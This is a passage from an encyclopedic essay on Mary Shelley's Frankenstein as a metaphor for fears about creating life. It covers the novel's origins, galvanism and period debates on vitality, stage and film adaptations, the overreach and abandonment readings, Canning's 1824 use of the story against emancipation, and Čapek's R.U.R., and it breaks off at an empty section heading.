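# Frankenstein as a Metaphor for Fears About Creating Life, and Its Part in the Reception of New Technologies

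## The novel of 1818 and the versions most people know

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus*, published in London in 1818, is an English novel about a student who makes a living being and deserts it. Since the 1820s people have used the story to talk about politics, machines and, most of all, new work in science. The name comes up in arguments about genetic engineering, embryo research, modified food and artificial intelligence. It usually stands for the fear that people will make something that lives or thinks and then lose control of it, though some use it to mean that nobody should make such a thing, and others that its maker owes it care. Many people who know the popular image have never read the book, which differs from it a good deal. In the novel, "Frankenstein" is the surname of the maker, Victor. The being he makes has no name, and scholars now mostly call it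 the creature.

### The story

Robert Walton, an English explorer bound for the North Pole, writes to his sister from a ship caught in the ice. His crew have seen a gigantic figure driving a dog sledge north. The next morning they take aboard a second traveller, the half-frozen Victor Frankenstein, who tells Walton his life story. Victor grows up in Geneva reading the alchemists, then goes to the university of Ingolstadt and turns to chemistry. He watches corpses decay and discovers how to give life to dead matter. He spends nearly two years building a human body, which he makes about eight feet tall because small parts slow him down. It opens its eyes on a November night. Victor chose its features for their beauty, but now finds the whole hideous. He runs out of the room, and when the creature comes to his bedside with a hand stretched out, he runs again. He returns the next day to find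 it gone, claps his hands for joy, and tells nobody what he has made.

In the middle of the book, the creature meets Victor on an Alpine glacier and tells its own story. It has learned to speak and read by secretly watching a poor family, the De Laceys, in their cottage, and it has read Milton's *Paradise Lost*. When it showed itself to the family, they drove it off. It has since strangled Victor's small brother William and planted evidence on Justine Moritz, a servant in the Frankenstein household, who was executed for the murder. It asks Victor to make it a female companion and promises to take her far away from people. Victor agrees and starts work on a Scottish island, but tears the unfinished female apart because he fears the pair would breed. The creature kills his friend Henry Clerval and, on Victor's wedding night, his bride Elizabeth. Victor hunts it into the Arctic and dies aboard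 Walton's ship. The creature mourns over the body, tells Walton it means to burn itself to death, and disappears across the ice.

### Geneva 1816, London 1818 and 1831

Mary Godwin, later Mary Shelley, was eighteen in the summer of 1816, when she and the poet Percy Shelley were Lord Byron's neighbours on Lake Geneva. The eruption of Mount Tambora in the Dutch East Indies had spoiled the weather across much of the world, and rain kept the party indoors. They read ghost stories aloud from a book that the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in its entry *Shelley, Mary Wollstonecraft*, identifies as *Fantasmagoriana*, a French selection from a German collection. Byron proposed that each of them write a ghost story. *The Vampyre*, by his doctor, John Polidori, originated that summer. Mary Godwin had to admit every morning that she had not thought of a story.

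The only account of how Mary Shelley got past her block is her own later one, published in the 1831 edition and reproduced in Toronto Metropolitan University's *Author's Introduction*. She had been listening to Byron and Percy Shelley discuss whether anyone would ever discover the principle of life. They talked about a rumour that Erasmus Darwin, the physician and grandfather of Charles, had kept a piece of vermicelli in a glass case until it began to move. She notes that she is reporting what people said of Darwin, not what he did. They thought someone might be able to make the parts of a creature and put them together. In bed that night, neither asleep nor quite thinking, she saw "the pale student of unhallowed arts" kneeling beside the thing he had assembled. The next day she wrote "It was on a dreary night of November", the words that open the chapter of the finished novel in which the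 creature wakes.

Lackington's, a firm that published books on magic, brought the novel out in three volumes without an author's name. Karen O'Brien, in the University of Oxford's *Frankenstein by Mary Shelley*, gives the sale as 500 copies and notes that many readers took the writer for a man. Percy Shelley was the natural guess, since he had written the preface and arranged the contract. A second edition followed in 1823. The revised edition of 1831 carried Mary Shelley's name and a new introduction, in which she says that she has mended the style and left "the core and substance of it untouched". Marymount University's annotated *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* reasonably calls this somewhat disingenuous. According to its comparison of the two texts, the revision removes some of the science and makes Victor, who brings about his own ruin in 1818, more at the mercy of fate.

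### How Victor does it

Shelley says almost nothing about how Victor brings the creature to life. He gathers "the instruments of life" around him to "infuse a spark of being into the lifeless thing". The candle is nearly out and rain is falling when the creature opens a yellow eye. Walton hopes to learn the secret, but Victor refuses to tell him, saying that it would lead Walton to the same misery. Shelley says more about the raw materials. Victor takes bones from charnel houses and much else from the dissecting room and the slaughterhouse, so the creature is presumably part animal. Victor has not raised anyone from the dead. He hopes to do that one day, but at the time of the experiment he "found it impossible".

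Shelley calls Victor's equipment "chemical", though most people, and many scholars, would say that he used electricity to bring the creature to life. In *Frankenstein and Chemistry*, the literary scholar Mary Fairclough quotes one critic who likens the instruments of life to a galvanic battery and another who pictures a gigantic one. She then shows that a big machine fits the plot badly, because Clerval clears the apparatus out of Victor's sight while Victor is recovering from his breakdown, and Victor later packs it and takes it on a tour of England and Scotland. The great battery that the chemist Humphry Davy used at the Royal Institution in London had 2,000 double plates and would have been too big to take on such a tour. Shelley's journal for October 1816 records that she was reading Davy, and Victor's teacher Waldman sounds very like him when he tells his students that modern chemists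 have gained "new and almost unlimited powers".

Fairclough leaves Victor's method open. Chemists of the time believed that electricity and chemical attraction were closely connected but could not say how, and she thinks Shelley used that obscurity deliberately. This seems the safest reading. The text gives some support for electricity in the word "spark" and in an early episode where lightning destroys an oak and Victor's father builds a small electrical machine to explain it. The strongest hint is in the *Author's Introduction*, where Shelley remembers the figure of her waking dream stirring "on the working of some powerful engine" and mentions galvanism by name. But she wrote that thirteen years after the novel came out, when the story had already been on the stage for eight years.

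### What its first readers knew about life and death

Galvanism takes its name from Luigi Galvani, an Italian physician who found that the legs of dead frogs kicked when he applied a spark, and concluded that animals have an electricity of their own. Alessandro Volta thought that the metals in Galvani's circuit were responsible. To prove it, he stacked discs of different metals in liquid and made the first battery, which he announced in 1800. Giovanni Aldini, Galvani's nephew, defended his uncle's theory with public demonstrations, first on frogs and later on people.

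Aldini's most famous subject was George Forster, who was hanged at Newgate in London on 17 January 1803 for the murder of his wife and child. The Murder Act of 1752 had added dissection to the penalty for murder, so the body went to the surgeons, but Aldini experimented on it first. According to the report in *The Times*, quoted in the historian Iwan Morus's essay on the experiments behind the novel, *Frankenstein* (2018), the jaw quivered and one eye opened when Aldini applied the current to the face. Later the right hand rose and clenched, and the legs moved. Some of those watching thought that Forster was about to revive, but the current had only made his muscles contract. An official of the Surgeons' Company went home and, according to a contemporary account, died of fright. Shelley's creation scene also includes an opening eye and convulsed limbs.

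Ordinary rescue work did more than Aldini to blur the line between the living and the dead. Sharon Ruston (2015), in *The Science of Life and Death in Mary Shelley's Frankenstein*, describes the Royal Humane Society, which two doctors founded in London in 1774 to teach people how to revive the drowned. The society paid rescuers for trying, and more for succeeding, and held an annual procession of people it had "raised from the dead". Shelley's mother, the feminist writer Mary Wollstonecraft, may have owed her life to its methods. After jumping from Putney Bridge, she complained that someone had "inhumanly" brought her back. James Curry, one of the Shelleys' doctors, published a guide to telling "absolute" death from "apparent" death, but the only certain sign he could give was putrefaction. Victor goes further than Curry when he calls life and death "ideal bounds", meaning bounds that exist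 only in people's minds, but in a direction that readers would have recognised.

Meanwhile two London surgeons were quarrelling in public about what life is. John Abernethy argued in an 1814 lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons that the arrangement of a body's parts cannot explain why it is alive. He thought a fine substance, either electricity or something like it, had to be "superadded" to the matter. William Lawrence, who also lectured there and was another of the Shelleys' doctors, answered that life is simply all the body's functions working together and needs no extra ingredient. American Scientist (2022), reviewing a later book by Ruston, quotes Lawrence's gibe that the vital principle is "like a camel, or like a whale", or whatever one pleases. The dispute was dangerous because many people took Abernethy's principle to be much the same thing as the soul, so Lawrence seemed to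 be denying the soul as well. After he printed his lectures in 1819, the outcry forced him to withdraw the book and give up his hospital post. He got the post back only by publicly denouncing his own views.

Scholars disagree about which surgeon's view Victor's experiment fits. Ruston thinks it follows Abernethy's, because Victor discovers a principle of life, builds a body to receive it, and then puts the principle into the body. Shelley's wording supports her, since Victor talks of preparing "a frame for the reception" of life. The reviewer in American Scientist objects that the creature seems to run on matter alone and that nobody in the book asks, in a religious sense, whether it has a soul. Neither side can settle the matter from the text, because Shelley never says what the "spark of being" was.

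Morus goes too far in maintaining that neither the author nor her first readers saw anything fantastic in the novel. Ruston quotes a reviewer of the time who found "an air of reality attached to it" because of its links to current science. But the preface, after noting that Darwin and some German physiologists thought the event behind the story possible, disclaims "the remotest degree of serious faith" in it and calls it "impossible as a physical fact". Readers in 1818 could recognize the science without expecting anyone to repeat the experiment.

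### The play, the film and the name

With so few copies in print, the story owed its early fame to the theatre. *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein*, a melodrama by Richard Brinsley Peake, opened at the English Opera House in London on 28 July 1823 and ran for 37 performances. Before it opened, the philosopher William Godwin wrote to his daughter, Mary Shelley, that a success would be "some sort of feather in the cap" of the novelist (Forry prints the letter in *The Hideous Progenies of Richard Brinsley Peake*). Godwin then arranged the second edition of the novel to profit from the play's success.

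Peake's *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein* added songs, which the theatre's licence required, and a nervous servant called Fritz. The audience never sees the experiment. Fritz stands on a footstool to spy through a small window into the laboratory, where a blue flame turns red and Frankenstein shouts "It lives! it lives!" Moments later the creature smashes through the door in smoke and red fire and leaps down to the stage. Frankenstein has already called his attempt "impious". At the same point in the novel, he speaks of horror, disgust and disappointment, but not of the sin of rivalling God. Chemers considers *Presumption* typical of the plays and films, which generally make playing God the crime.

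The larger change in the play is that the creature cannot talk. In the book it argues its case well and at length. Theatre audiences could watch what it did and guess at its feelings, but could not hear what it held against its maker. The National Library of Medicine's exhibition brochure, *Penetrating the Secrets of Nature*, describes the result as "a speechless and remorseless killer". "Remorseless" is unfair to the play. Peake's stage directions have the creature approach Frankenstein "with gestures of conciliation", and Frankenstein responds by threatening it with a sword. In another scene Thomas Potter Cooke, who played the creature, tried to catch notes of music in his hands. The reviewer for *The Times* complained that the monster was in places too gentle to serve as a proper punishment.

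Adapters drew on earlier adaptations at least as much as on the novel. Romantic Circles' *Plays of Frankenstein* cites a catalogue of 96 stage versions up to 1986, including burlesques, a musical comedy and a farce. Thomas Edison's company made the first film in 1910, in which the creature rises from something like a cauldron. The Public Domain Review's *Frankenstein (1910)* reports that an intertitle attributes how the creature turns out to "the evil in Frankenstein's mind". James Whale's 1931 film for Universal Studios was based on a 1927 London play by Peggy Webling. The film cost $290,000 and earned more than $12 million, and it contains nearly everything in today's popular image of Frankenstein.

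Whale showed the creation scene that Peake had hidden. His Frankenstein, now called Henry, works in a watchtower among electrical machines by the designer Kenneth Strickfaden, inside slanting sets which Scifist (2019) traces to German expressionist cinema. Fritz returns as a hunchbacked assistant, who goes to a medical college to steal a brain, drops the jar marked "normal" and takes the one marked "abnormal". This gives the creature's violence a cause that the novel does not contain. Shelley's creature begins well disposed and turns to murder after people reject it, whereas the film's creature has the brain of a criminal. The film came out when researchers were examining the brains of dead convicts for physical signs of criminality. The creature's famous flat head also comes from the transplant, because the make-up artist, Jack Pierce, reasoned that a surgeon would cut the skull straight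 across and hinge it like a lid. The film does not blame the brain consistently, because Fritz also torments the captive creature, which then kills him, and Boris Karloff, who played it without speech, made it pitiable. But a viewer can still come away thinking that a better brain would have prevented the trouble, which the novel gives no reason to believe.

The creature originally had no name. After seeing Peake's play in August 1823, Mary Shelley praised Cooke in a letter that The Common Reader quotes, and she put a dash in place of his role's name. A nameless lead in a story called *Frankenstein* was likely to end up with the title as his name. An English cartoon of 1843 attacked the Irish as a brutish monster under the heading "The Irish Frankenstein", which could refer to either the maker or the creature. In Webling's play the maker gives the creature his own name. After 1931 Karloff's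 face appeared on posters with the single word "Frankenstein", and later on masks and toys, and mistakenly calling the creature Frankenstein became ordinary usage. Film-makers keep returning to the story, most recently Guillermo del Toro in 2025, but most people still use the name for the square-headed figure that cannot speak.

### Metaphor, frame and forecast

People may use this figure in several ways when they argue about technology, and three terms help to distinguish these uses.

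A Frankenstein metaphor describes a real technology, its makers or its results in terms of the story. For example, someone might say of a product that "the company has built a Frankenstein's monster."

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some aspects of it and so suggests what the issue is about. A journalist who introduces a new laboratory technique with the story of Frankenstein frames it as a matter of control and leaves its price and medical uses in the background, even though every statement in the article may be accurate.

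A forecast is a claim, based on evidence, about what will happen or how likely it is, and it can turn out wrong. "Within thirty years a chemist will do what Victor Frankenstein did and bring an assembled body to life" is worded as a forecast and could be checked thirty years later, but it counts as one only if there is evidence for it. Someone who warns that a laboratory is creating a Frankenstein's monster is using a metaphor, and very likely a frame. To make a forecast as well, the speaker would need to say what the monster will do and why anyone should expect it.

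## What the novel fears about making life

People who accuse a laboratory of making a Frankenstein's monster may mean either of two complaints. On the overreach reading, Victor does wrong by making life at all, because he trespasses on what belongs to God or to nature. On the abandonment reading, he does wrong by deserting what he has made, so the story is about a maker's duties. The first complaint is a reason to stop the work, while the second is a reason for the makers to take continuing responsibility for what they make. Shelley's 1818 text has plenty of evidence for both readings, mostly in four scenes.

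### The grateful species

Victor learns how to give life before he decides what to do with it. He "hesitated a long time" over how to use his power, and wondered whether to begin with something simpler than a man. The science writer Philip Ball (2011), in *Unnatural*, complains that Shelley never explains why Victor goes straight on to make a human being, though she does explain a little. Victor's doubts are all about whether he can do it. He worries that his materials are poor and that the result may be imperfect, then cheers himself with the thought that even a failure would lay the foundations for later success. He does not ask what would become of an imperfect creature once it was alive.

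Victor does imagine the gratitude he will receive. "A new species would bless me as its creator and source," he tells Walton, adding that no father could claim a child's gratitude so completely. Ball finds some altruism here as well as egotism, because Victor also expects the new beings to be "happy and excellent". That is fair, but Victor takes their happiness for granted and makes no plans for it, not even getting clothes for the first of them.

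### The open eye

When the creature wakes, Victor runs before it has done anything except breathe and move. Its looks cannot have entirely surprised him, since he had been gazing at it for months and admits that it was ugly while unfinished, but he cannot bear to see the same face move. He throws himself on his bed and dreams that he kisses Elizabeth and she turns into his mother's corpse. He wakes to find the creature holding up the bed curtain. "He might have spoken, but I did not hear," he says, and the hand it stretched out was "seemingly" meant to detain him. Victor had no idea what the creature wanted, and its gesture also resembles a newborn child reaching towards the nearest face.

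Victor is just as quick to judge the creature two years later. A flash of lightning shows it to him near the place where William died, and he decides at once that it is the murderer: "The mere presence of the idea was an irresistible proof of the fact." He happens to be right, but his only evidence is that it was there and is hideous. Others who see the creature reason in much the same way. After it pulls a drowning girl out of a river, the man with her shoots it in the shoulder. Only the blind old father in the cottage gives it a hearing.

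### The meeting on the ice

When the creature asks Victor, "How dare you sport thus with life?", it is objecting that he gave life carelessly and now proposes to take it back just as carelessly. People often quote the line, probably the creature's best known, as a protest against making living things, but in Shelley it comes directly after "You purpose to kill me." Victor has greeted the creature by threatening to trample it to dust, and a moment later he offers to put out "the spark which I so negligently bestowed".

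The creature then offers terms: "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine". It claims that it began good, that misery made it a fiend, and that happiness would make it virtuous again. If Victor refuses, it will kill his remaining friends. This is both an appeal to justice and blackmail, and a reader can reasonably give more weight to either. Victor loathes the creature but concedes the appeal. William and Justine are already dead when, he says, he first felt "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were" and saw that he ought to have made it happy before complaining of its wickedness.

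The creature asks Victor for a companion, arguing that it is malicious because it is miserable, and miserable because it is alone. It is alone because its appearance repels people ("the human senses are insurmountable barriers to our union"). A female as ugly as itself would not reject it, so making one would remove the cause of its crimes. It swears that the pair would go to the wilds of South America and live on acorns and berries. Victor objects that a being so hungry for human sympathy will return to seek it, and that the oath may be a trick. He eventually agrees, partly because he thinks justice requires it and partly, as he admits, because he is afraid.

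### The companion

One evening on the Scottish island, with the female half built, Victor changes his mind, reasoning more carefully than he ever did at Ingolstadt. He knows no more about her disposition than he knew about the first creature's, and she may turn out far worse. The creature has sworn to leave Europe, but she has not, and as a "thinking and reasoning animal" she may well refuse to keep "a compact made before her creation". The two may also hate each other, or she may prefer human beauty and leave the creature alone again and angrier than before. If they get on and go to America as promised, they will have children, and a "race of devils" may endanger humankind's existence. Victor decides that he has no right to put every later generation at risk for his own peace.

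The Dutch philosopher Henk van den Belt (2017), in *Frankenstein, or the beauty and terror of science*, compares this to the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from something that may do grave or irreversible damage, even without proof that it will. The comparison is a good one because the harm Victor fears is vast and irreversible, and would fall on people who had no say. He has already run one such experiment and seen how it turned out. The point about the oath is also sound, since nobody can promise on behalf of a person who does not yet exist. Oddly, though, Victor first credits the female with a will of her own when it becomes a reason to destroy her.

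Victor's argument against making a female creature has three weak places, one of which is the step about children. He first says that she might refuse, that the two creatures might hate each other, or that she might leave. Then he says that children "would" follow and that a race of devils "would" spread over the earth. He has no grounds for this certainty, or for calling the children "devils" unless malice is hereditary. The creature's own history suggests that it learned malice from the way people treated it. The argument doesn't depend on malice, however, because a larger and hardier species could crowd people out without bearing them any ill will. Van den Belt cites Nathaniel Dominy and Justin Yeakel, who modelled the competition between Victor's new species and ours in 2016 and concluded that he had good reason to refuse. But their model depends on a breeding rate for a species that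 has never had a living female.

Victor also overlooks a milder safeguard than destroying the female creature. He is building her body himself, so he could presumably make her unable to bear children. That would not settle his worry about her temper, but it would remove the danger to the human race, which is his deciding reason for destroying her. He considers only finishing her as planned or tearing her up, and he asks no one's advice because nobody else knows she exists.

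The most serious gap in Victor's reasoning is that he counts only the dangers of making a second creature. The first has told him what it will do if he refuses, and it has killed before. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a general form of this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. He argues that there are usually risks on both sides, so a rule that considers only one side gives no guidance. Victor attempts the full comparison only on his deathbed, when he says that he owed the creature happiness but that his duties to his "fellow-creatures" weighed more because "they included a greater proportion of happiness or misery". Even a small chance of human extinction could outweigh the deaths of Clerval and Elizabeth, but Victor could not know whether that chance was real. His comparison also depends on excluding the creature from his "fellow-creatures", although the term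 ought to fit it better than anyone.

Victor acts on emotion as well as argument when he destroys the creature's unfinished companion. He looks up, sees the creature grinning at the window, and pulls the body apart "trembling with passion".

### Trespass or desertion

Most of the 1818 evidence for the overreach reading comes from Victor himself. He warns Walton "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge" and how unwise it is for a man to aspire "to become greater than his nature will allow". He remembers working with "profane fingers" in "the unhallowed damps of the grave". The creature seems to agree with him, since it plans to burn its body so that no "curious and unhallowed wretch" can learn from the remains how to make another. The subtitle refers to Prometheus, who in Greek myth stole fire from the gods and was punished for it. Shelley makes the case most plainly in her 1831 introduction,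 where she says how frightful it would be to "mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world". The biologist Stephen Jay Gould was wrong to claim in 1996 that the theme of rivalling God is not in her account, and Van den Belt quotes the introduction against him.

Still, Victor's warnings against ambition are inconsistent. When Walton's sailors ask to turn back from the ice, he gets up from his sickbed and urges them to "be men, or be more than men", which is the ambition he has been warning Walton against. His last advice is to avoid ambition, even in science, but he then partly retracts this by adding that "yet another may succeed". His one general rule, which has little to do with God, is that a study is "unlawful" if it weakens a person's affections and taste for simple pleasures. By that test, his work at Ingolstadt was wrong because it led him to neglect his family and stop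 writing home.

The evidence for the abandonment reading is stronger. The creature accuses Victor of abandoning it, and Victor, though its enemy, accepts the charge on the glacier and again as he is dying, when he says that he "was bound towards" the being he had made. The 1818 title page carries three lines from *Paradise Lost* in which Adam asks his Maker whether he had ever requested to be made. According to the notes in Marymount's annotated Shelley, the 1831 edition dropped them. So readers of the first edition began with a creature's complaint, while readers of the revised edition met the remark about mocking the Creator. In a review written at the time, Percy Shelley gave the moral as "Treat a person ill, and he will become wicked."

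Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, turned this into a lesson about technology in general. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), which van den Belt quotes, he wrote that the real issue in the novel is "the plight of things" that people create without "a context of sufficient care". He thought inventors should keep working after a prototype leaves the laboratory, to help their inventions find a suitable place in society. The French sociologist Bruno Latour made the idea famous in a 2012 essay, "Love Your Monsters". In the text that Autonomies reposted, he calls the desertion of the creature "Frankenstein's real sin" and concludes that "we must care for our technologies as we do our children". The Breakthrough Institute, which published Latour's essay, announced in *The Monsters of Bruno Latour* that it had implications for green politics and the precautionary principle.

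Several critics think that this lets the inventors off too lightly. The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, starts from Latour's essay and charges that scientists and ethicists have ignored or reversed the book's moral teachings. Clive Hamilton, in *Love Your Scapegoats*, answers Latour by rewriting the plot so that Professor Waldman makes the monster, then stays and glories in what he has done, while Victor is only the nervous assistant who runs away. The joke has a point, because many inventors are devoted to their inventions, and this has not always made the inventions safe.

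Van den Belt adds two objections that seem right. Everyone knows roughly what it means to care for a child, but it is far from clear what it means to care for a device. And if neglect is the only danger, the public may discuss how to look after a new technology but has no reason to ask whether anyone should make it. He notices that scholars at Arizona State University, who promoted the care reading for the novel's bicentenary, left out the destruction of the companion. In that scene Frankenstein tries to act responsibly and decides not to make something. Frankenstein's reasons don't fit the overreach reading either, since he worries about what her descendants would do to people and never mentions offending God.

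The political theorist Eileen Hunt avoids the first of these objections by treating the creature as a person. In *Mary Shelley and the Rights of the Child* (2017), she reads the novel as a series of thought experiments about an unloved and neglected child, and argues that children have a right to love. Her *Artificial Life After Frankenstein* (2020) extends the argument to beings that people might one day make by artificial means. Hunt sees the creature as someone Victor can wrong, which is much closer to what Shelley wrote than Latour's version, in which a neglected machine may do no more than cause trouble for the people around it.

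The novel does not support the idea that a better father would have been enough. In its last speech, the creature blames many people besides Victor. It asks Walton why he does not hate Felix De Lacey, who drove it from the cottage, or the man who shot it, and whether it is "the only criminal, when all human kind sinned against me". Gould saw this, and said that Victor had a duty to teach the creature and also to teach other people to accept it, which would have been difficult for one student.

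### Birth and parenthood

The critic Ellen Moers argued in *Literary Women* (1976) that *Frankenstein* is a story about birth, and particularly about the revulsion a parent can feel towards a newborn. Shelley's life makes this easy to believe. Her mother died as a result of giving birth to her. Ball recounts that Shelley's first baby was born prematurely in February 1815 and died within two weeks, and that later that year she dreamed she had brought it back to life. She had a second child, William, by the time she began the novel, and she gave his name to the creature's first victim.

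Details in the novel also fit the birth reading. Victor talks of "incredible labour and fatigue", and spends a winter, a spring and a summer on the body. The biographer Anne Mellor has pointed out that Walton's letters, which enclose the whole story, span nine months, from 11 December to 12 September. The birth reading also accounts for Victor's dream about his dead mother, which has no obvious place in a story about the dangers of chemistry. In 1831 Shelley called the novel her "hideous progeny" and bade it "go forth and prosper". In *Womb and Doom*, Adam Briggle (2018) opens an essay on Frankenstein "as Mother and Maker" with that line.

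None of this proves what Shelley meant, and critics can use a novelist's bereavements to explain almost anything in her work. But the reading does change the argument about overreach. Every parent brings someone into the world who did not ask to come. Victor is unusual because he does it alone. Ball describes him as a man who takes over "even this aspect of a woman's power", which is a kind of trespass against women rather than God. Victor's solitude also means that when he runs out of the room, the creature has no other parent to care for it.

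### Who counts as disposable

Another fear is that if people can manufacture living beings, they will come to treat all living beings, including themselves, as products to use, price or discard. Writers made this argument in full only after the rise of factories prompted it, but parts of it are already in Shelley's novel. Victor says that a churchyard was to him "merely the receptacle of bodies deprived of life", and he "tortured the living animal" to learn how to animate dead matter. On the island he puts the female creature's remains in a basket with stones and sinks them at sea to avoid alarming the peasants, although he "almost felt" that he had mangled a living human being. The creature understands its position, and tells Victor that he "would not call it murder" if he threw it into a crevasse, because it is "the work of your own hands".

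The life valued least in the novel belongs to Justine Moritz, an ordinary human being. The court at Geneva condemns her because she was out all night and had a miniature of Victor's mother in her pocket. Her confessor threatens her with excommunication and hell until she admits to a murder she did not commit. Victor knows she is innocent but says nothing about the creature because he fears people would think him mad. He then decides that her sufferings "did not equal mine". The creature, which planted the miniature, thanks "the sanguinary laws of man" for teaching it how to do harm. In the prison, Elizabeth speaks bitterly of executioners who believe "that they have done a great deed" when their hands are covered in innocent blood. Shelley removed this attack on the courts in 1831, according to the notes to Marymount's Shelley.

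The novel only partly supports the claim that making life leads people to value it less. The judges of Geneva condemn Justine, who is innocent, without knowing that Victor has made a living being. But Shelley does show that Victor readily thinks of the creature as his to destroy, and more readily because he made it.

### Canning's creature

Politicians were calling their opponents monsters long before *Frankenstein* was published. Chris Baldick's *In Frankenstein's Shadow* (1987), the standard history of these uses, begins with the quarrel over the French Revolution. Edmund Burke described revolutionary France as a monster. Radicals, including Shelley's mother, answered that the people behaved monstrously because their rulers had brutalised them. The creature makes nearly the same argument when it says that misery made it a fiend. After the novel appeared in 1818, writers on either side could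 borrow its story. In *Mary Barton* (1848), Elizabeth Gaskell compared uneducated workers to the monster, which she called Frankenstein, and said that it had no soul. But she also asked why the rich had made the workers what they were, a question missing from the cartoon "The Irish Frankenstein".

One of the earliest and most consequential borrowings from the novel came from George Canning, the foreign secretary, on 16 March 1824. Britain had banned its slave trade in 1807, but hundreds of thousands of people were still enslaved in its colonies. In 1823 the Commons had resolved to improve their condition and to prepare them for civil rights at the earliest safe date. That August thousands of enslaved people rose in Demerara, in South America, and the colonists brutally suppressed the rising. In his speech, printed in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, Canning presented an order for Trinidad that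 forbade overseers to carry whips in the fields, limited the flogging of men to twenty-five lashes in a day, and set up an official protector of slaves. He argued that emancipation would have to wait.

Canning argued against immediate emancipation by alluding to the novel, which he called a recent romance without naming it. He told the House that the enslaved African had the body and strength of a man but the mind of a child. Freeing him at once, he claimed, would produce something like the creature, whose maker gave it the limbs of a giant but could not give it a sense of right and wrong, and recoiled when he saw what he had done. Canning said the enslaved were "not yet in a fit state to receive the boon" of freedom, and that any improvement for the enslaved man must come "through the medium of his master".

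Canning took from the story the creature's strength, its violence and its maker's regret, but left out nearly everything the creature says. Shelley's creature has a sense of right and wrong from early on, and at the end it condemns itself more severely than Walton does. It learns to talk and read within months, so it does not need a long tutelage. Canning's version is closer to the speechless figure in Peake's play of the summer before.

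Canning also changed what the act of creation stands for. Victor makes a being who did not exist before, but the people Parliament would have freed were already men and women, with families and opinions, whom others held by force. By comparing their release to the creature's first breath, Canning made freedom look like a dangerous experiment and slavery like the normal state of things. He also shifted the blame. Shelley's creature becomes dangerous because of what others do to it, so a slaveholder who read the novel carefully might have concluded that he should stop mistreating the people he enslaved. Canning placed the danger in the creature's own defective mind, which turned the same fear into a reason to leave the slaveholder in charge.

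Canning told the House that West Indian slavery differed from all other kinds because of a "physical alienation" arising from "the indelible difference of colour". The creature in the novel blames the same sort of aversion for all its troubles, a parallel Canning could have used but did not. He treated the aversion as a fixed fact to legislate around and did not ask who was in the wrong.

The abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton spoke next. He approved of the Trinidad order but pointed out that it would reach only 30,000 people, while Jamaica had 350,000 and Barbados 70,000, and that at this rate ten centuries might pass before the enslaved were free. Defenders of slavery also said that enslaved women were licentious and therefore unfit for liberty. Buxton replied, according to Hansard, that nobody could expect modesty from women whom the law allowed others to strip and whip in front of a crowd.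 The creature makes the same argument on the glacier, though Buxton did not draw on the novel.

Some modern readers find Canning's use of the book perverse. The philosopher Lewis Gordon (2018), in *Decolonializing Frankenstein*, calls Shelley an anti-colonialist and reads the story as an attack on conquest, noting that Walton, the explorer, gives up his voyage and sails home. But Walton turns back because his crew insist, and he resents it. Better evidence for Gordon's reading is that the creature weeps when it hears what happened to the native peoples of America, and that Victor names the destruction of Mexico and Peru among the harms men do when a pursuit consumes them. Canning's listeners, however, could follow his reference without having read these passages. According to History in Focus, slaveholders played a crucial part in deciding when abolition came and what form it took. Parliament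 passed the Abolition Act in 1833, nine years after the speech. It paid the owners £20 million and required most of the people it freed to go on working for them as "apprentices", unpaid for most of the week.

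## Factory-made life in R.U.R. and Brave New World

Victor Frankenstein makes one living being by hand and destroys a second before it wakes. A century later, writers began to imagine companies and governments that produce such beings by the thousand. The Czech writer Karel Čapek set the pattern with his play *R.U.R.: Rossum's Universal Robots*, published in 1920. When it reached New York, the Nevada State Journal's *Russians at Large* (1922) described the play's inventor as going into "the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale". Čapek centred his story on a fear that Shelley had only touched on, that people who can manufacture and sell living beings will place little value on life.

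Čapek's brother Josef coined the word "robot" for the play, according to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*. He took it from *robota*, the Czech word for drudgery and for the forced labour that peasants owed their lords until 1848. This bondage was fairly recent history for Czechs in 1920, as Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own* points out, so the first audiences associated the word with serfdom before it came to mean a machine.

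### A worker without the extras

In R.U.R., Old Rossum, a physiologist, goes to an island to study sea animals and discovers a substance that behaves like living matter. He wants to prove that God is unnecessary, so he tries to copy a human being down to the last gland. The work takes him ten years, and the man he makes lives for three days. A younger Rossum, an engineer, thinks it absurd to take longer than nature to make a man. He goes through human anatomy and leaves out whatever does not help a worker to work. Harry Domin, who runs the company when the play begins, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that a worker has no need to feel happy or play the piano, just as "a gasoline motor must not have tassels or ornaments".

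The robots look human, speak, and remember everything. The factory mixes their flesh in vats and spins their nerves in a mill, and a poster in Domin's office advertises a model for the tropics at 150 dollars. Helena has come on behalf of a humanitarian league that wants to free the robots, but she cannot tell that Domin's secretary, Sulla, is a robot. Domin offers to prove it by sending Sulla to the dissecting room. When Helena protests at the killing, he tells her that nobody can kill a machine. One of his scientists, Dr Gall, is trying to give robots a sense of pain, because without it they carelessly break their fingers in the machinery. He admits that it will not make them happier. When a robot wears out, the company reduces it to raw material, according to a review of the New York production reprinted in the online literary journal Blackbird (2022).

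Ten years later robots do nearly all the world's work, governments have armed them and sent them to war, and women have stopped having children. Čapek gives no medical cause. Gall says people have become superfluous and that one might think nature had taken offence at the factory. Alquist, the company's builder, who still lays bricks to calm himself, blames a life without work or need. The universities petition the company to make fewer robots, but the shareholders refuse.

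Gall has meanwhile altered a few hundred robots at Helena's request. She was afraid of them and hoped that if they were more like people, they would understand people and could not hate them. The robots revolt, denounce humans as parasites, and kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. But Helena has burned Rossum's formula, and Alquist cannot reconstruct it. Without it, the robots cannot make more of themselves, and they wear out after about twenty years. In the final scene, Alquist threatens to dissect one of a pair of young robots, and each offers to die in place of the other. He takes this for love and sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

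Life loses its value in R.U.R. in two ways. The company treats robots as stock, so it treats pain as a way to reduce breakages. Human labourers then lose their market value, because a robot will do the same job for less than they need to live on. Nobody in the play decides that people are worthless. Domin sincerely wants to free mankind from toil, and he still defends that aim to Alquist in their last hour, in a scene that Blackbird also reprints. Alquist replies that the shareholders "dream of dividends, and their dividends are the ruin of mankind".

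### What Čapek said he meant

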